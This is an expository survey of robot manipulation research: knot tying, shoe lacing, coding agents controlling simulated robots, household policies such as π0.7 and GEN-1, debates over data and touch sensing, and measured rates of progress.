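Shoelace bows also need the rods to hold their two loops during tightening. Pulling the ends tightens an overhand knot but undoes a bow, which is why people use bows on shoes. Mathematicians call the bow an "unknot" because joining its ends would produce only a tangled circle. People hold the loops with their fingers. Here, rods hold them while a robot arm lifts the middle of the bow off the other rods and the motors finish pulling.

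This worked in all ten trials, without a camera, a touch sensor or a trained network. The device removes uncertainty instead of measuring it, as a factory does by bolting its machines in place. But every new knot needs a new fixture, which takes about ten minutes to design and a few hours to print. The team tested only two thicknesses of yarn. The method can tie knots only around simple objects such as rods and rings, and it can't tie knots whose strands have to touch while the knot is forming. The ten trials covered only the top part of a shoelace knot, without the overhand knot below it and without a shoe.

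### Learning to arrange knots in simulation

TWISTED-RL uses one method to tie many knots, but only in simulation. Its planner represents a knot as a series of crossings. Because a crossing either exists or doesn't, the planner can use ordinary search to find moves that lead to the target knot. The available moves are making a loop, pulling one strand across another, and passing an end over or under a strand.

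A trained network then has to carry out each move. It chooses which link of the rope to grasp, where to put it and how high to lift it on the way. During training, the network received a reward of 1 for producing the planned crossing, −1 for any other change in the crossings and 0 for no change. It could therefore shift the rope into a better position first without a penalty. On easy knots, it averaged 2.5 grasps per planned move.

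An earlier system, TWISTED, allowed only one grasp per move and learned from random handling of the rope. Random handling tends to untangle a rope, so complicated knots rarely appeared in its data. Collecting that data took three weeks and produced more than 165 million examples, over 99% of which had to be thrown away. The new system learns by practising instead, and its successes at two crossings become starting points for learning the third. Each network needed two million practice steps, which took at most four days.

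| Target | TWISTED | Best version of TWISTED-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Three crossings, easy | 100% | 100% |
| Three crossings, medium | 0% | 44% |
| The same, with an hour instead of 30 minutes | 0% | 62% |
| Three crossings, hard | 0% | 46% |
| Three crossings, 30 mixed targets | 0% | 61% |
| Four crossings, ten common targets | 10% | 26% |

Arrangements are labelled "medium" if they appeared 120 to 130 times in TWISTED's random data and "hard" if they appeared once. This may explain why TWISTED-RL, which never used that data, did about equally well on both. The ten four-crossing targets were the most common ones in the same data, so the 26% probably overstates how well the system would do on four-crossing knots in general. The table gives the best of the four versions of the system that Freund and colleagues tried, but that version beat TWISTED by too much for this choice to affect the comparison.

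The solved knots included the overhand and the figure-eight, which the earlier system had failed to tie. But to count as solved, a knot only had to have the same crossings as the target. Nobody tightened the knots, and many of the targets were probably tangles that would come undone if pulled tight.

The simulation also removed most of what makes rope difficult for a real robot. The gripper floated without an arm, and the system always knew the rope's exact shape, including strands that would be hidden from a camera. When a move went wrong, the planner could continue from an earlier arrangement of the rope. The success rates therefore measure how often the system found a working series of moves within the time limit. A robot with a real rope would have only one attempt at each move, unless it could undo its mistakes.

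### Bows and neckties on real robots

The robots that have tied things outside a simulator learned mostly from people. *Our latest advances in robot dexterity* (Google DeepMind, 2024) describes ALOHA Unleashed, a system that learned from recordings of people remotely controlling a two-armed robot in tasks such as tying a shoelace and hanging up a shirt. Its network used a diffusion method, which starts with random noise and turns it step by step into a movement. After training, the system straightened the laces of a shoe on a table and tied them in a bow.

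That demonstration was important because it showed that a trained policy can tie a bow with ordinary grippers and no mould. But the announcement gives a success rate only for a different system, which inserted a plug into a socket (64%), so it doesn't show how reliably the robot can tie a shoelace.

A necktie is harder to knot in one respect, because it is a wide band that can twist and fold as well as bend. In *TieBot*, Peng, Lv and colleagues (2025) taught a two-armed robot to tie one from a video demonstration. Their software estimated the tie's shape at successive points in the video and used those shapes as intermediate goals in a simulator.

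Training had two stages, because a real robot has no access to the tie's exact shape. The first network learned to reach each goal using full information from the simulator. The second learned to imitate the first using only a point cloud, the set of surface points that a depth camera measures. The second network controlled the real robot, which knotted the tie in 5 of 10 trials. With so few trials, the true success rate could be from about 20% to 80%.

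Surgeons tie knots in thread much thinner than a shoelace, and a surgical knot that is too tight can damage the tissue it holds. Robots have long tied such knots in laboratories. In 2010, van den Berg and colleagues recorded a person guiding two robot arms through a knot by hand, then had the robot repeat the motion faster and faster, until it moved several times as fast as the person. Repeating a recorded motion works best when the thread starts in the same place every time, as it can in a laboratory but not inside a patient. A result from 2010 is also weak evidence of what surgical robots can do now.

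### Threading a lace through an eyelet

Threading a shoelace depends more on accuracy than on the order of crossings. *GR-RL* (2025), by ByteDance's Seed research group, describes a wheeled robot with two seven-jointed arms and cameras on its head and wrists. The robot picks up the correct end of the lace, pushes it through the correct eyelet, passes it to the other gripper and pulls it tight.

The group started with a VLA trained on recordings of people controlling the robot. This policy succeeded 45.7% of the time, and three further steps improved it.

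| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| Copying all the recordings | 45.7% |
| Leaving out the mistakes in them | 61.6% |
| Adding mirror images | 72.7% |
| Practising on the real robot | 83.3% |

People hesitate and make mistakes when they steer a robot through such fine work, and a network trained to copy them learns the mistakes too. ByteDance Seed therefore trained a second network, a critic, to predict from each moment of a recording whether the attempt would succeed. When the prediction fell sharply, the person had usually just made a mistake, such as missing the eyelet, and the researchers removed that part of the recording. The critic could also identify apparent steps backwards that were useful, such as putting the lace down to get a better grip.

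The mirror images were an easy way to get more data. The researchers flipped every picture, swapped the movements of the two arms and changed "left" to "right" in the instructions.

For the last step, the robot practised by reinforcement learning. Ordinary trial and error adds small random changes to the robot's movements, but a change of a few millimetres makes the lace miss the hole. The VLA, like ALOHA Unleashed, produces its movements from random noise, so a small extra network learned to choose that noise instead of altering the movements directly. The movements still resembled the ones people had recorded, but the robot could learn which worked best.

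According to ByteDance Seed's announcement of *GR-RL* (2025), this practice took about 150 attempts. That figure excludes 673 earlier attempts by the robot, which the researchers used to prepare the critic, so the total is over 800. During practice, the success rate over the latest 24 attempts rose above 90%. This is consistent with the final rate of 83.3%, because a policy with that success rate would score above 90% in about a fifth of 24-attempt series by chance.

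It is unclear whether the 83.3% is the success rate for a whole shoe or for a single eyelet. *GR-RL* claims this rate for threading a lace through "multiple eyelets", and the announcement describes lacing an entire shoe. But to earn the reward in training, the robot only had to thread the lace through the correct eyelet and put it down on the table. If the 83.3% is per eyelet, a robot that gets one try at each would thread six in a row only about a third of the time.

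According to ByteDance Seed, the robot tried again when the lace slipped, and it freed a lace stuck under the shoe before threading it. The group also reports that the policy's behaviour sometimes became unstable during practice. The announcement calls this the first real-robot shoe lacing with reinforcement learning, but the paper acknowledges that earlier robots had laced shoes with planned motions and ready-made primitives. Those methods had more trouble handling unfamiliar arrangements and recovering from failures.

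GR-RL's policy had no touch sensors. *TouchGuide* (2026) uses touch to guide a trained policy. This helps because the gripper never catches the lace in quite the same place, and the lace's angle in the gripper determines which way the robot should push. TouchGuide's test was easier in other ways, because a printed holder kept the shoe still and a clamp presented the lace at an angle that varied by only about 30 degrees either way. But after the first eyelet, the lace usually pointed the wrong way for the next one, and the two arms had to adjust it repeatedly.

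### What coding agents can do with rope

Google DeepMind wrote in 2024 that a large language model could explain how to tie a shoe but could not do it, even with a robot's body. Coding agents have since attempted related tasks in simulation. The Embodied First Exam includes a suite called RoboARC, in which robots with one or two arms untie knots, thread ropes through holes and free rings from wire puzzles.

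The agents did poorly at threading. In one task, Claude Opus 5.5 had to pass a rope through six holes in a wall using only the robot's sensors. It located the wall, the holes and the coiled rope from depth images, but the rope slipped out of the gripper whenever the robot turned its wrist, and the agent threaded none of the holes. In another task, the agents had to thread a bundle of fibres through rings around a post. All eight failed, seven of them at the first fibre, with 17 of the 18 stages still to come.

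These failures happened even though the simulator made the rope easier to hold. According to Wang and colleagues, RoboARC attaches a grasped rope rigidly to the gripper and lets it slip only when the pull exceeds 60 to 65 newtons, roughly the weight of a six-kilogram bag, for a fiftieth of a second. Opus 5.5 must therefore have either pulled very hard on the rope when it turned the wrist or never gripped it properly.

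Across the exam, agents failed at 24% of threading and hanging stages with full access to the simulator and at 49% with sensors only. Knowing the rope's position does not fully explain the difference, because even with exact positions and unlimited resets, GPT-6 Astra solved 23 fewer of its earlier failures at precise stages than with full access. Of those 23, 15 involved threading, assembling parts or following a path. The tiny simulation steps that full access allows may be especially useful when a soft end must go through a small hole.

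RoboARC's totals combine its knots with wire puzzles, blankets and other tasks, so they don't show how often an agent untied a knot. A loose knot may be easier to untie than to tie, since even random handling tends to untangle a rope. But with a tight knot, the robot first has to find a strand it can pull without making the knot tighter. Researchers have built robots specially for untangling, such as SGTM 2.0 (2023), by Shivakumar and colleagues, which untangles long real cables and moves the cable to see it better when the picture is unclear.

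The coding agents tested by Jia and colleagues and by Ge and colleagues folded towels and clothes with real robots, but neither team asked its agent to tie a knot. Their success with cloth doesn't show that they could tie one, because a towel can be folded slightly crooked, but an overhand knot falls apart if one crossing is wrong.

A language model could probably already write the planning part of a knot-tying system. TWISTED-RL's planner is an ordinary program that searches through crossings, and coding agents write such programs well. The difficult part was getting the rope to make each crossing, which took millions of practice steps even with perfect knowledge of the rope's shape. An agent would have a better chance if it could call a trained policy for each crossing instead of choosing every movement itself, but it would still need a way to check which strand was on top.

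### An unfamiliar rope, another knot, a moving foot

Robots and fixtures have tied overhand knots, bows and neckties in the real world, each with equipment or training prepared for the task. None of the systems described here has been shown to be capable of walking up to a person and tying their shoe.

A different rope could cause a failure. By the capstan equation, halving the friction more than doubles the force that gets past a full turn, so a pull that tightens a cotton lace might make a slippery one slide out of place. A stiff cord also tends to spring open when the gripper lets go, which the gripper has to do partway through an overhand knot. Varying the rope during training might help, as varying the friction did for DrEureka's robot dog. But success with two kinds of yarn or one simulated rope is weak evidence that a robot could tie an unfamiliar rope.

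TWISTED-RL provides the best evidence on unfamiliar knots, because its planner accepts any target that its three moves can reach and its networks learn moves instead of whole knots. Its score of 61% on 30 mixed targets suggests that a robot need not learn every knot separately, though that result depends on a simulated rope with no hidden parts. Wang, Bell and Balkcom's fixtures can also produce many different knots, but each knot requires its own printed fixture.

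A shoe is harder to tie when someone is wearing it. Google DeepMind's demonstration used a shoe lying on a table, and TouchGuide used a holder to keep the shoe still. A person's foot moves, and a shift of a few millimetres can make a lace miss an eyelet. The foot also pushes the two sides of the shoe apart, so the first overhand knot has to stay tight while the robot forms the loops of the bow. People often hold that knot with a finger, but a robot with two grippers needs both for the loops. The robot would also have to pull the laces firmly enough to close the shoe without hurting the wearer.

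## Folding, assembling and household work by trained policies

The robots that lace shoes and tie bows learned mostly from recordings of people steering them. The same kind of training has worked better for handling laundry and cardboard boxes and for kitchen work. Most of these tasks tolerate more error than tying a knot does.

### From a demonstration to half a second of motion

The American company Physical Intelligence, which made the VLA π0.5, has published detailed accounts of how it trains its models. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer model that starts from Gemma 3, a Google network that already links pictures to text. Gemma can recognise a sleeve but can't output motor commands, so the engineers add a smaller network, the "action expert", to produce them.

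People then supply examples by teleoperation, steering the robot's arms through a task such as folding a shirt while a computer records the camera pictures, joint positions and commands, typically 50 times a second. In training, the network receives the pictures and the instruction from one moment of a recording and learns to predict the commands that came next.

The policy predicts 50 commands at a time, a batch called an action chunk. On most of the company's robots, a chunk covers one second of motion. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 commands (0.3 to 0.5 seconds of motion) before switching to a new chunk predicted from newer pictures. This closed loop is much faster than one that waits for a language model's replies, but it is usually still too slow to save a glass that slips out of the gripper.

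A robot can often make a movement in several good ways, and a network that averaged them could fail. If half the recordings show the gripper passing a cup on the left and half on the right, the average path goes straight through the cup. The action expert avoids this by building each chunk from random noise, much as ALOHA Unleashed did for shoelaces. Different noise can lead to different paths, but each path resembles one that people have used.

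Copying also suffers from what researchers call compounding errors. Most demonstrations show people doing the job well. If the robot grips a sleeve slightly further along than anyone did in the recordings, the next picture will differ from those in training, so the next prediction will be a little worse. The error can grow until the robot is in a situation no recording covers.

### Practice on the robot

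One remedy is to let the robot make its own mistakes and learn from them. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe a method called Recap, which repeats three steps:

1. The robot attempts the task. A person marks the attempt as a success or failure, and sometimes takes over the controls to correct a mistake.
2. A second network learns to estimate, from any moment of an attempt, how much longer success will take.
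3. The VLA trains on all the recordings, with a label on each movement to show whether it helped.

If the second network estimates that a shirt will take another 40 seconds, its estimate one second later should be 39. If the robot has caught both sleeves by then and the estimate is 35, the movement saved four seconds and is labelled "Advantage: positive". If the robot has dropped a sleeve and the estimate is 55, the movement added 16 seconds and is labelled "Advantage: negative". When the robot works on its own, its prompt always includes the positive label, so the VLA produces movements like the ones that helped. ByteDance's shoe-lacing project used a similar network to remove people's mistakes from the recordings, whereas Recap keeps them and labels them as bad examples.

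| Task on a real robot | Time limit | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Take a T-shirt or shorts from a basket and fold it | 200 s | over 90% success |
| Fold a button-up shirt | 500 s | under 90%, but about half as many failures |
| Make a double espresso | 200 s | over 90%, with about half as many failures |
| Fold, label and stack a cardboard box | 600 s | about 90% for folding and for labelling |
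| Fold one orange T-shirt with the collar up | 200 s | 97% |

Practice also more than doubled the number of espressos the robot made and button-up shirts it folded per hour. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. An uninterrupted run can still include badly folded shirts, so these runs are better evidence that the robots can keep working than that they do the work accurately.

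The amount of practice needed varied by task. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts were enough, without human corrections. Boxes took two rounds of 960 attempts, 360 of them with corrections. The box attempts would have taken 320 hours of robot time if each had used the full ten minutes. People also had to judge the attempts and reset the scene, as they did in much of the work with coding agents.

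The robots are still slow. Epoch AI, a research organisation that surveyed robot capabilities in 2026, estimates that Physical Intelligence's robots take about five times as long as a person to fold a towel and at least ten times as long to fold jeans. Turning an inside-out T-shirt the right way and folding it takes about 20 times as long.

### Twenty steps in a row

A 95% success rate is good for folding a towel but poor for one step of a long job. If a job has 20 steps, each with an independent 95% chance of success, the robot completes the whole job only 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of the time. That rises to 82% at 99% per step and 98% at 99.9% per step. To complete 90% of these jobs, the robot needs a success rate of about 99.5% per step.

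Steps in real work are not independent. A crooked first fold makes the second one harder, which can make the true figure worse than the calculated one. But retrying helps here, as it did when coding agents swapped blocks. If the robot notices every failure and gets one more try at each step, a 95% success rate per step is enough to complete all 20 steps 95% of the time.

That only works for mistakes the robot can undo. It can pick up a dropped towel, but Amin and colleagues rightly count an espresso as failed if the robot spills the coffee. Laundry is therefore an easier place to start than cooking, even though cloth is harder to model than a coffee cup.

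### One model for many jobs

Recap produced a separate model for each job. The later π0.7 is a single model that makes coffee, folds laundry and builds boxes. Ai and colleagues report that it roughly matched Recap's specialized models without extra training for any one task. On boxes and varied laundry, it completed more items per hour than those models did.

It learned partly from the specialists' recorded attempts, including failures. Each recording has text labels for its speed, its quality on a scale from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. In use, the prompt specifies quality 5, no mistakes, and a speed near the fast end of the recordings.

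Ai and colleagues tested whether the labels mattered by training eight models on laundry recordings. They used the best 30%, 50% or 80% of the recordings, or all of them, each with and without labels. The models trained with labels kept improving as the researchers added more recordings, even though the average quality of the recordings fell, whereas extra recordings could make a model trained without labels worse.

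In one test, π0.7 folded shirts with two UR5e arms, heavy industrial arms for which the company had no laundry recordings. It succeeded 80% of the time. Ten experienced human operators, steering those arms through the same task for the first time, succeeded 80.6% of the time. So the model had learned something about folding that did not depend on one robot's body. But the operators were steering an unfamiliar machine, and people folding shirts by hand are faster and almost never fail.

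The team also tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data, giving it 14 sequences of three to six instructions, such as tidying objects and wiping up spills. It followed instructions much better than the company's earlier models. Across their experiments, Ai and colleagues report success rates often above 90% for familiar tasks and 60% to 80% for new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. By the calculation above, 80% is far too low for a long job unless the robot can recover from mistakes.

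Physical Intelligence's model announcement, *π0.7* (2026), describes a robot that was told only to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. It made a few false starts and completed part of the task. It did much better when a person told it each step, such as opening the air fryer or picking up the potato. The company then used those spoken steps to train a planner that gave the instructions without the person. This takes less work than recording new demonstrations, but someone still had to know how to break the task into steps.

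The air fryer may not have been new to the model. After a long search, the company found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, along with related material in a public data set. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell which tasks are new to a model with so much training data.

### A company's claim of 99%

The highest success rates come from *GEN-1*, which Generalist, another American robotics company, announced in April 2026. Generalist first trained the model on half a million hours of recordings from devices that people wore on their hands or bodies during ordinary activities, then added about one hour of robot data for each task.

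| Task | No earlier training | GEN-0, the previous model | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service a robot vacuum cleaner | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Fold a box | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Pack a phone | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The company advertises the averages as a general improvement, but they match the results of just these three tasks. It does not say how many trials the percentages are based on, and it concedes that not every task it tried reached 99%.

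Generalist also shows long runs without human help, including 86 T-shirts, more than 200 boxes and more than 1,800 packed blocks. A robot with a true success rate of 99% would get through 200 boxes in a row only about 13% of the time. So either GEN-1 was more reliable than 99% at boxes, or the company chose a lucky run, or the robot made mistakes and corrected them itself, which would be to its credit. In one example with car parts, when the robot held a washer badly, it put the washer down and picked it up again, or used its other hand.

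Generalist's GEN-1 folds a box in 12.1 seconds, compared with about 34 seconds for GEN-0 and for Physical Intelligence's π0 on identical boxes. The timing covered only the folding, and Generalist does not compare it with a person's time. The robot worked faster than in the demonstrations it had learned from, so a robot that learns by copying people can work faster than they steer it.

The company ran these tests on tasks it chose. They are good evidence that a trained policy can repeat a narrow job many times, but weaker evidence of how it would handle a box of a different design.

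### What works outside demonstrations

The table gives some findings from Epoch AI's survey of how close robots are to routine use on concrete tasks. The results for Figure, a humanoid robot maker, come from the company's own videos, and the furniture and cooking results also come from demonstrations.

| Task | Evidence | Speed | New objects or places | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick varied warehouse items | over 99%, according to interviews with roboticists | close to a person's | many object types, in a space built for the robot | in production |
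| Sort packages (Figure) | over 95% in a one-hour unedited video | about 4 times slower | not shown | works in the laboratory |
| Tidy a bedroom (Physical Intelligence) | often needs more than one try | slow | new homes and objects | works in the laboratory |
| Clean a kitchen | parts of the job only; Figure's robot loads larger dishes | Figure's is about 40% slower | some new homes, but not for Figure | significant limits |
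| Insert and turn a key (Physical Intelligence) | about 52% on average across a set of hard tasks that included this one | about 5 times slower | not shown | significant limits |
| Assemble furniture | a robot positions planks and a person drives the screws | not given | not shown | early research |
| Cook simple meals | single skills, such as grilling meat | a sandwich took 2.5 times as long | not shown | early research |

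According to Epoch AI, the main obstacle between a demonstration and a useful product is transfer, meaning success with objects and places outside the training data. Trained policies showed this weakness on the simulated RoboDojo tasks, where they lost most of their success when objects appeared in unfamiliar positions. Transfer is likely to be a bigger problem in homes, where new objects can arrive at any time, than in warehouses, where the shelves can stay the same for years.

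The strongest evidence of robots doing paid work with cloth comes from the company DYNA. According to Epoch AI, its robots folded over 200,000 towels for commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed a quality check. Someone can refold the roughly 2,000 that failed. DYNA also reports folding more than 850 napkins in 24 hours, with 99.4% success and no human help, at about 60% of human speed. That is about one napkin every 100 seconds, which implies that a person takes a full minute. This seems slow, so the speed figure is somewhat doubtful, though the napkins may have needed an elaborate fold.

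Connectors are a useful comparison because a factory can keep them in the same place. Epoch AI reports that a research robot inserted four types of rigid plug, such as USB and HDMI, with a 100% success rate, but took 27 seconds per plug. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 plugged cables into the front of a computer and unplugged them. The battery maker CATL claims that its humanoids plug flexible cables into battery packs with 99% reliability at human speed. Nobody had shown a robot connecting the cables inside a cramped computer case.

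Physical Intelligence has also put its models to work with business partners. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports the company's claim that a laundry robot worked without human control 92% of the time. At that rate, a person would have to control the robot for about 38 minutes of an eight-hour shift. The figure does not measure how many clothes the robot folded correctly. A second robot reportedly packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse, or about one every 22 seconds.

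### Do robots lack data?

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that robots have far too little training data to repeat the success of language models. In a 2025 article, he estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model.

By that measure, robots are still far behind. Amin and colleagues trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, or a few years of continuous work. Generalist's half a million hours amount to 57 years, about 1/1,750 of Goldberg's figure. The comparison is crude, because an hour of pictures and motion contains more raw information than an hour of reading, though much of it repeats. A robot may also need less variety in its data to fold laundry than a language model needs to discuss any subject.

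Developers reply first that larger data sets are already working. Generalist's results support this, especially the rise from 19% to 64% when GEN-0 received general training before learning the tasks. The further rise to 99% with GEN-1 is harder to interpret, because that model also had better training methods and learned from practice.

The laundry test with and without labels showed that a large dataset is not enough by itself. Variety also matters. When Ai and colleagues removed the most varied fifth of their robot data, the model did much worse on new tasks than when they removed a random fifth. More recordings of the same towels would therefore do little to help a robot use an unfamiliar appliance. Varied conditions can also take more data to learn. Epoch AI reports that Google DeepMind's shoelace robot reached 70% success on an easy version of its task with 2,000 demonstrations, but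 only 40% on a messier version with 3,000.

Another approach is to train on recordings of people, which are much cheaper to collect than recordings of robots. π0.7's training included videos filmed from a person's point of view, and Physical Intelligence has published research on how skills start to carry over from such videos to robots as models grow. GEN-1 is stronger evidence for this approach because its general training used no robot data. It still needed an hour on the robot for each task, since a person's hand moves differently from a gripper.

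That hour may shrink. *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, published by Generalist in August 2026, reports 59% average success on ten short tasks, such as twisting the lid off a jar, after a single demonstration. With five minutes of data per task and a brief round of training, the average rose to 83%. These rates are high for so little data, but a job requiring ten steps in a row, each with an 83% chance of success, would succeed only about 16% of the time.

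Robots can also collect data while they work. A fleet of 1,000 robots working 20 hours a day would record about 830 years of experience in a year. At that rate, they would need 120 years to reach Goldberg's figure, while 100,000 robots would need just over one. π0.7 performed worse when Ai and colleagues left out recordings of earlier models at work, which shows that such data is useful. But robots have to be good enough to sell before so many can be in use. Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to get them to that point, and the warehouse robots in Epoch AI's survey suggest that this can work for simple jobs.

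His argument holds up well for new homes and new tasks, where success rates are lowest. It is less convincing for a fixed job such as folding one kind of box, for which an hour of robot data and a good general model seem to be enough.

### Do robots lack touch?

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company that made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argued in a 2025 essay that humanoid robots will not become dexterous by learning from more videos and recorded movements, because these leave out what the hand feels. People with numb fingertips fumble when they try to light a match, even though they can see it.

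The folding results count against a strong version of this claim. Physical Intelligence's robots fold shirts, build boxes and lock a coffee holder into an espresso machine using cameras, joint positions and simple two-fingered grippers, with no touch sensors. ByteDance's robot also threaded shoelaces without touch sensing.

Other signals probably make up for some of what is missing. A wrist camera shows cloth wrinkling as the fingers close, and the measured opening of the gripper shows whether they are holding something thick. Too firm a grip also does little harm to cloth or cardboard, though it can crush a ripe tomato. A camera is less help with a key in a lock, because a slightly crooked key looks much like a straight one.

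Brooks's argument fits the harder tasks better. According to Epoch AI, the person who set the challenge that included the key called that task "a crazy hard precision skill especially without any force sensing". Physical Intelligence's robot unlocked a door, but slowly, and nobody has shown it opening a lock it hadn't trained on. Amazon's Vulcan, one of the few robots that already handle varied objects in real warehouses, has touch and force sensors, but its surroundings are also unusually well controlled, so this doesn't prove it needs them.

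The lack of touch also affects the training data. Generalist says that people steer robots slowly partly because they can't feel what the gripper is touching. The expert operators in the shirt-folding test presumably had the same problem, so their 80.6% may reflect the equipment as much as their skill. A person wearing a recording device can feel the object, and the recorded movements will reflect that. But if the device doesn't record force, the robot learns how the hand moved without learning what the hand was responding to.

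### Better hands

Several companies are now adding touch sensors to robot hands. eWeek's *1X Reveals Humanoid Robotic Hands That Can Pour Tea, Zip Jackets* (2026) describes a hand for 1X's humanoid robot NEO. The hand has 22 powered joints in the fingers and palm and three in the wrist, and its sensors measure pressure, contact location and sideways force on the skin. Measuring sideways force is especially useful because it changes when an object starts to slip, before a camera would show any movement. The joints also yield when something pushes against them, so a small error in position produces less force.

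In 1X's videos, the hands pick up coins, connect USB-C cables and close zips. The company says NEO's performance will now depend mainly on software and training data. The videos don't include success rates or trial counts, so they show what the hands can physically do, but not how often the robot succeeds.

The Robot Report's *Genesis AI introduces GENE-26.5 model for more dexterous robot manipulation* (2026) describes a more direct answer to Brooks. Genesis AI built a robot hand shaped like a human one and a matching glove with touch sensors. A person wears the glove during ordinary work, and it records movement and touch data that the company says transfers directly to the robot. In the company's own tests, the glove collected data up to five times as efficiently as teleoperation.

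Genesis AI bases its claim of "human-level" manipulation on a video in which its robot solves a Rubik's Cube, bundles wires and cooks a meal in 20 steps, including cracking an egg with one hand. It gives no success rates or numbers of trials. Even if the robot cooked the whole meal in one take, viewers can't judge its reliability without knowing how many attempts it made. A robot that got each step right 95% of the time would complete the meal about once in three attempts, and one that got each step right 80% of the time would complete it about once in 87.

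More joints also give a network more to learn. A two-fingered gripper can only open and close, but a hand with 22 joints can hold a cup in many more ways, including many bad ones. Recordings from simple grippers contain no finger movements or touch readings, so a company that switches to such a hand has to collect much of its data again. To measure how much the touch sensors help, it could train the same hand on the same task with and without their readings.

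## How fast the gap is closing

A new robot hand takes years to design and build, while new language models arrive every few months and can run on robots a laboratory already owns. So control code and fine handling can improve at different rates, and the number of robots in everyday use may lag behind both.

### Control code

Anthropic's Embody score rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. That is a 3.4-fold increase in a little under a year, or a doubling about every six months. But two models are weak evidence of a trend, and the score covers direct control, reinforcement learning and supervising a VLA as well as writing code.

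Individual results improve less steadily than the average. In the navigation tests, Berman and colleagues found clear improvements from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 and from Opus 4.7 to Mythos Preview. Overall performance changed little in between, though Opus 4.7 scored 24 points higher than Opus 4.6 at correcting incomplete turns and only 3% at getting past invisible walls, down from 15%. Some tests also can't measure further progress. The robot dog's balancing test, for example, seems to have lasted only about two seconds, which is too short to distinguish the best programs.

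The jump was much larger with ASPIRE, whose success rate at fitting a nut onto a simulated peg rose from 9% with Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, to 100% with Opus 5.5, released in September. One task can't establish a rate of progress, but it shows how quickly a skill can become reliable in simulation.

Project Fetch's speed-up of about 20 times compares people working with Claude to Claude working alone, so it is not a rate of this kind. A like-for-like comparison would be Opus 4.1 alone against Opus 4.7 alone, but Opus 4.1 never got far enough to have a finishing time.

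Anthropic says its models' progress on these tasks came from general improvements, not from a concerted effort on robotics. If so, robot programming may keep improving as long as other coding does.

### Fine handling

Most results on fine handling can't show a trend, because the task or the robot changed between tests. Google DeepMind's robot tied a bow in 2024 and ByteDance's threaded eyelets in 2025, but these were different jobs done with different arms. Scores for direct control of a simulated kitchen arm rose from 5.5% to 44%, but the tasks and the interface also changed. Generalist repeated the same three jobs and its score rose from 64% to 99%, but it didn't publish the number of trials.

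*Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) surveys less than four years of work, from the first such model to systems that clean unfamiliar homes. Such milestones show that trained policies can do more kinds of work than before, but not how fast they are improving at any one job.

The closest thing to a repeated physical test comes from the testing company Robocurve. In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) had nine language models directly control the same kind of two-armed robot. The six tasks were stacking bowls, putting three objects in a safe, sorting objects, capping a pen, packing and pouring fruit, and standing bottles upright. Each model made 20 attempts at each task, with up to 40 actions per attempt. For each action, the model specified each gripper's target position, angle and opening width.

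Attempts earned partial credit. For example, each object in the safe was worth 25%, and closing the lid earned the last 25%. The team fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the scores of record-setting models against their release dates, and found that the score doubled every 53.9 days between July and October 2026 (95% confidence interval: 36.1 to 59.5 days). Over the same months, the best rate of completing subtasks rose by a factor of 4.4 and the lowest cost per subtask fell by a factor of 6.2.

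This is fast, but the figure covers only a few months. It also can't be extended far, because the best models scored 45% to 48% and one more doubling would bring them close to the maximum. The score also depends heavily on the limit of 40 actions. Models rarely got stuck, and most attempts ended because the model ran out of actions or made a mistake it couldn't undo. The agent that Jia and colleagues tested had up to two hours per trial on the same kind of arm, and it completed most of its tasks. So part of the trend comes from newer models wasting fewer movements.

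The grading is another weakness. GPT-6 Astra, one of the nine models, judged every attempt from video, and a stage counted as complete even if the robot later undid it.

Progress was greatest where the robot could check its work and try again. In the stacking task, the bowls were too wide for the gripper, so the robot had to pinch the thin side wall. The gripper's reading looked the same whether it had caught the wall or closed on nothing. The five stronger models consistently lifted the bowl to check, and each completed the task in at least 70% of its attempts. The four weaker models often misread the gripper and regrasped bowls they were already holding, and none completed the task in more than 25% of its attempts.

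Other contact problems left the models unable to try again. For example, squeezing the curved pen lid could launch it out of reach. Standing up the bottles was harder still, and a robot stood up even one in only 6 of 180 attempts. This was partly due to the set-up, which placed the bottles so far from the robot that its arm was almost fully extended.

### Measuring tasks by how long they take people

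For software, the usual measure of progress is the length of task a model can complete. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, defines a model's 50% *time horizon* as the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. It fits a curve of the form

odds of success = e^(β · log₂(h/t)),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds are even.

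METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average β of roughly 0.6 for its software tasks. With that value, a model with a one-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 12 minutes, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 18 seconds. A model with a long horizon could therefore still fail too often to control a machine that handles glass.

| What doubled | Period | Doubling time |
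|---|---|---|
| Length of software tasks | 2019–2025 | 196 days |
| Length of software tasks | since 2023 | 131 days |
| Time between failures, Tesla's self-driving software | up to 2025 | about 20 months |
| Score on six real-robot tasks | July–October 2026 | 53.9 days |

The two software figures are METR's, as quoted in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Their 95% confidence intervals are 162 to 223 days and 107 to 161 days. They also depend on many estimated task lengths, because METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

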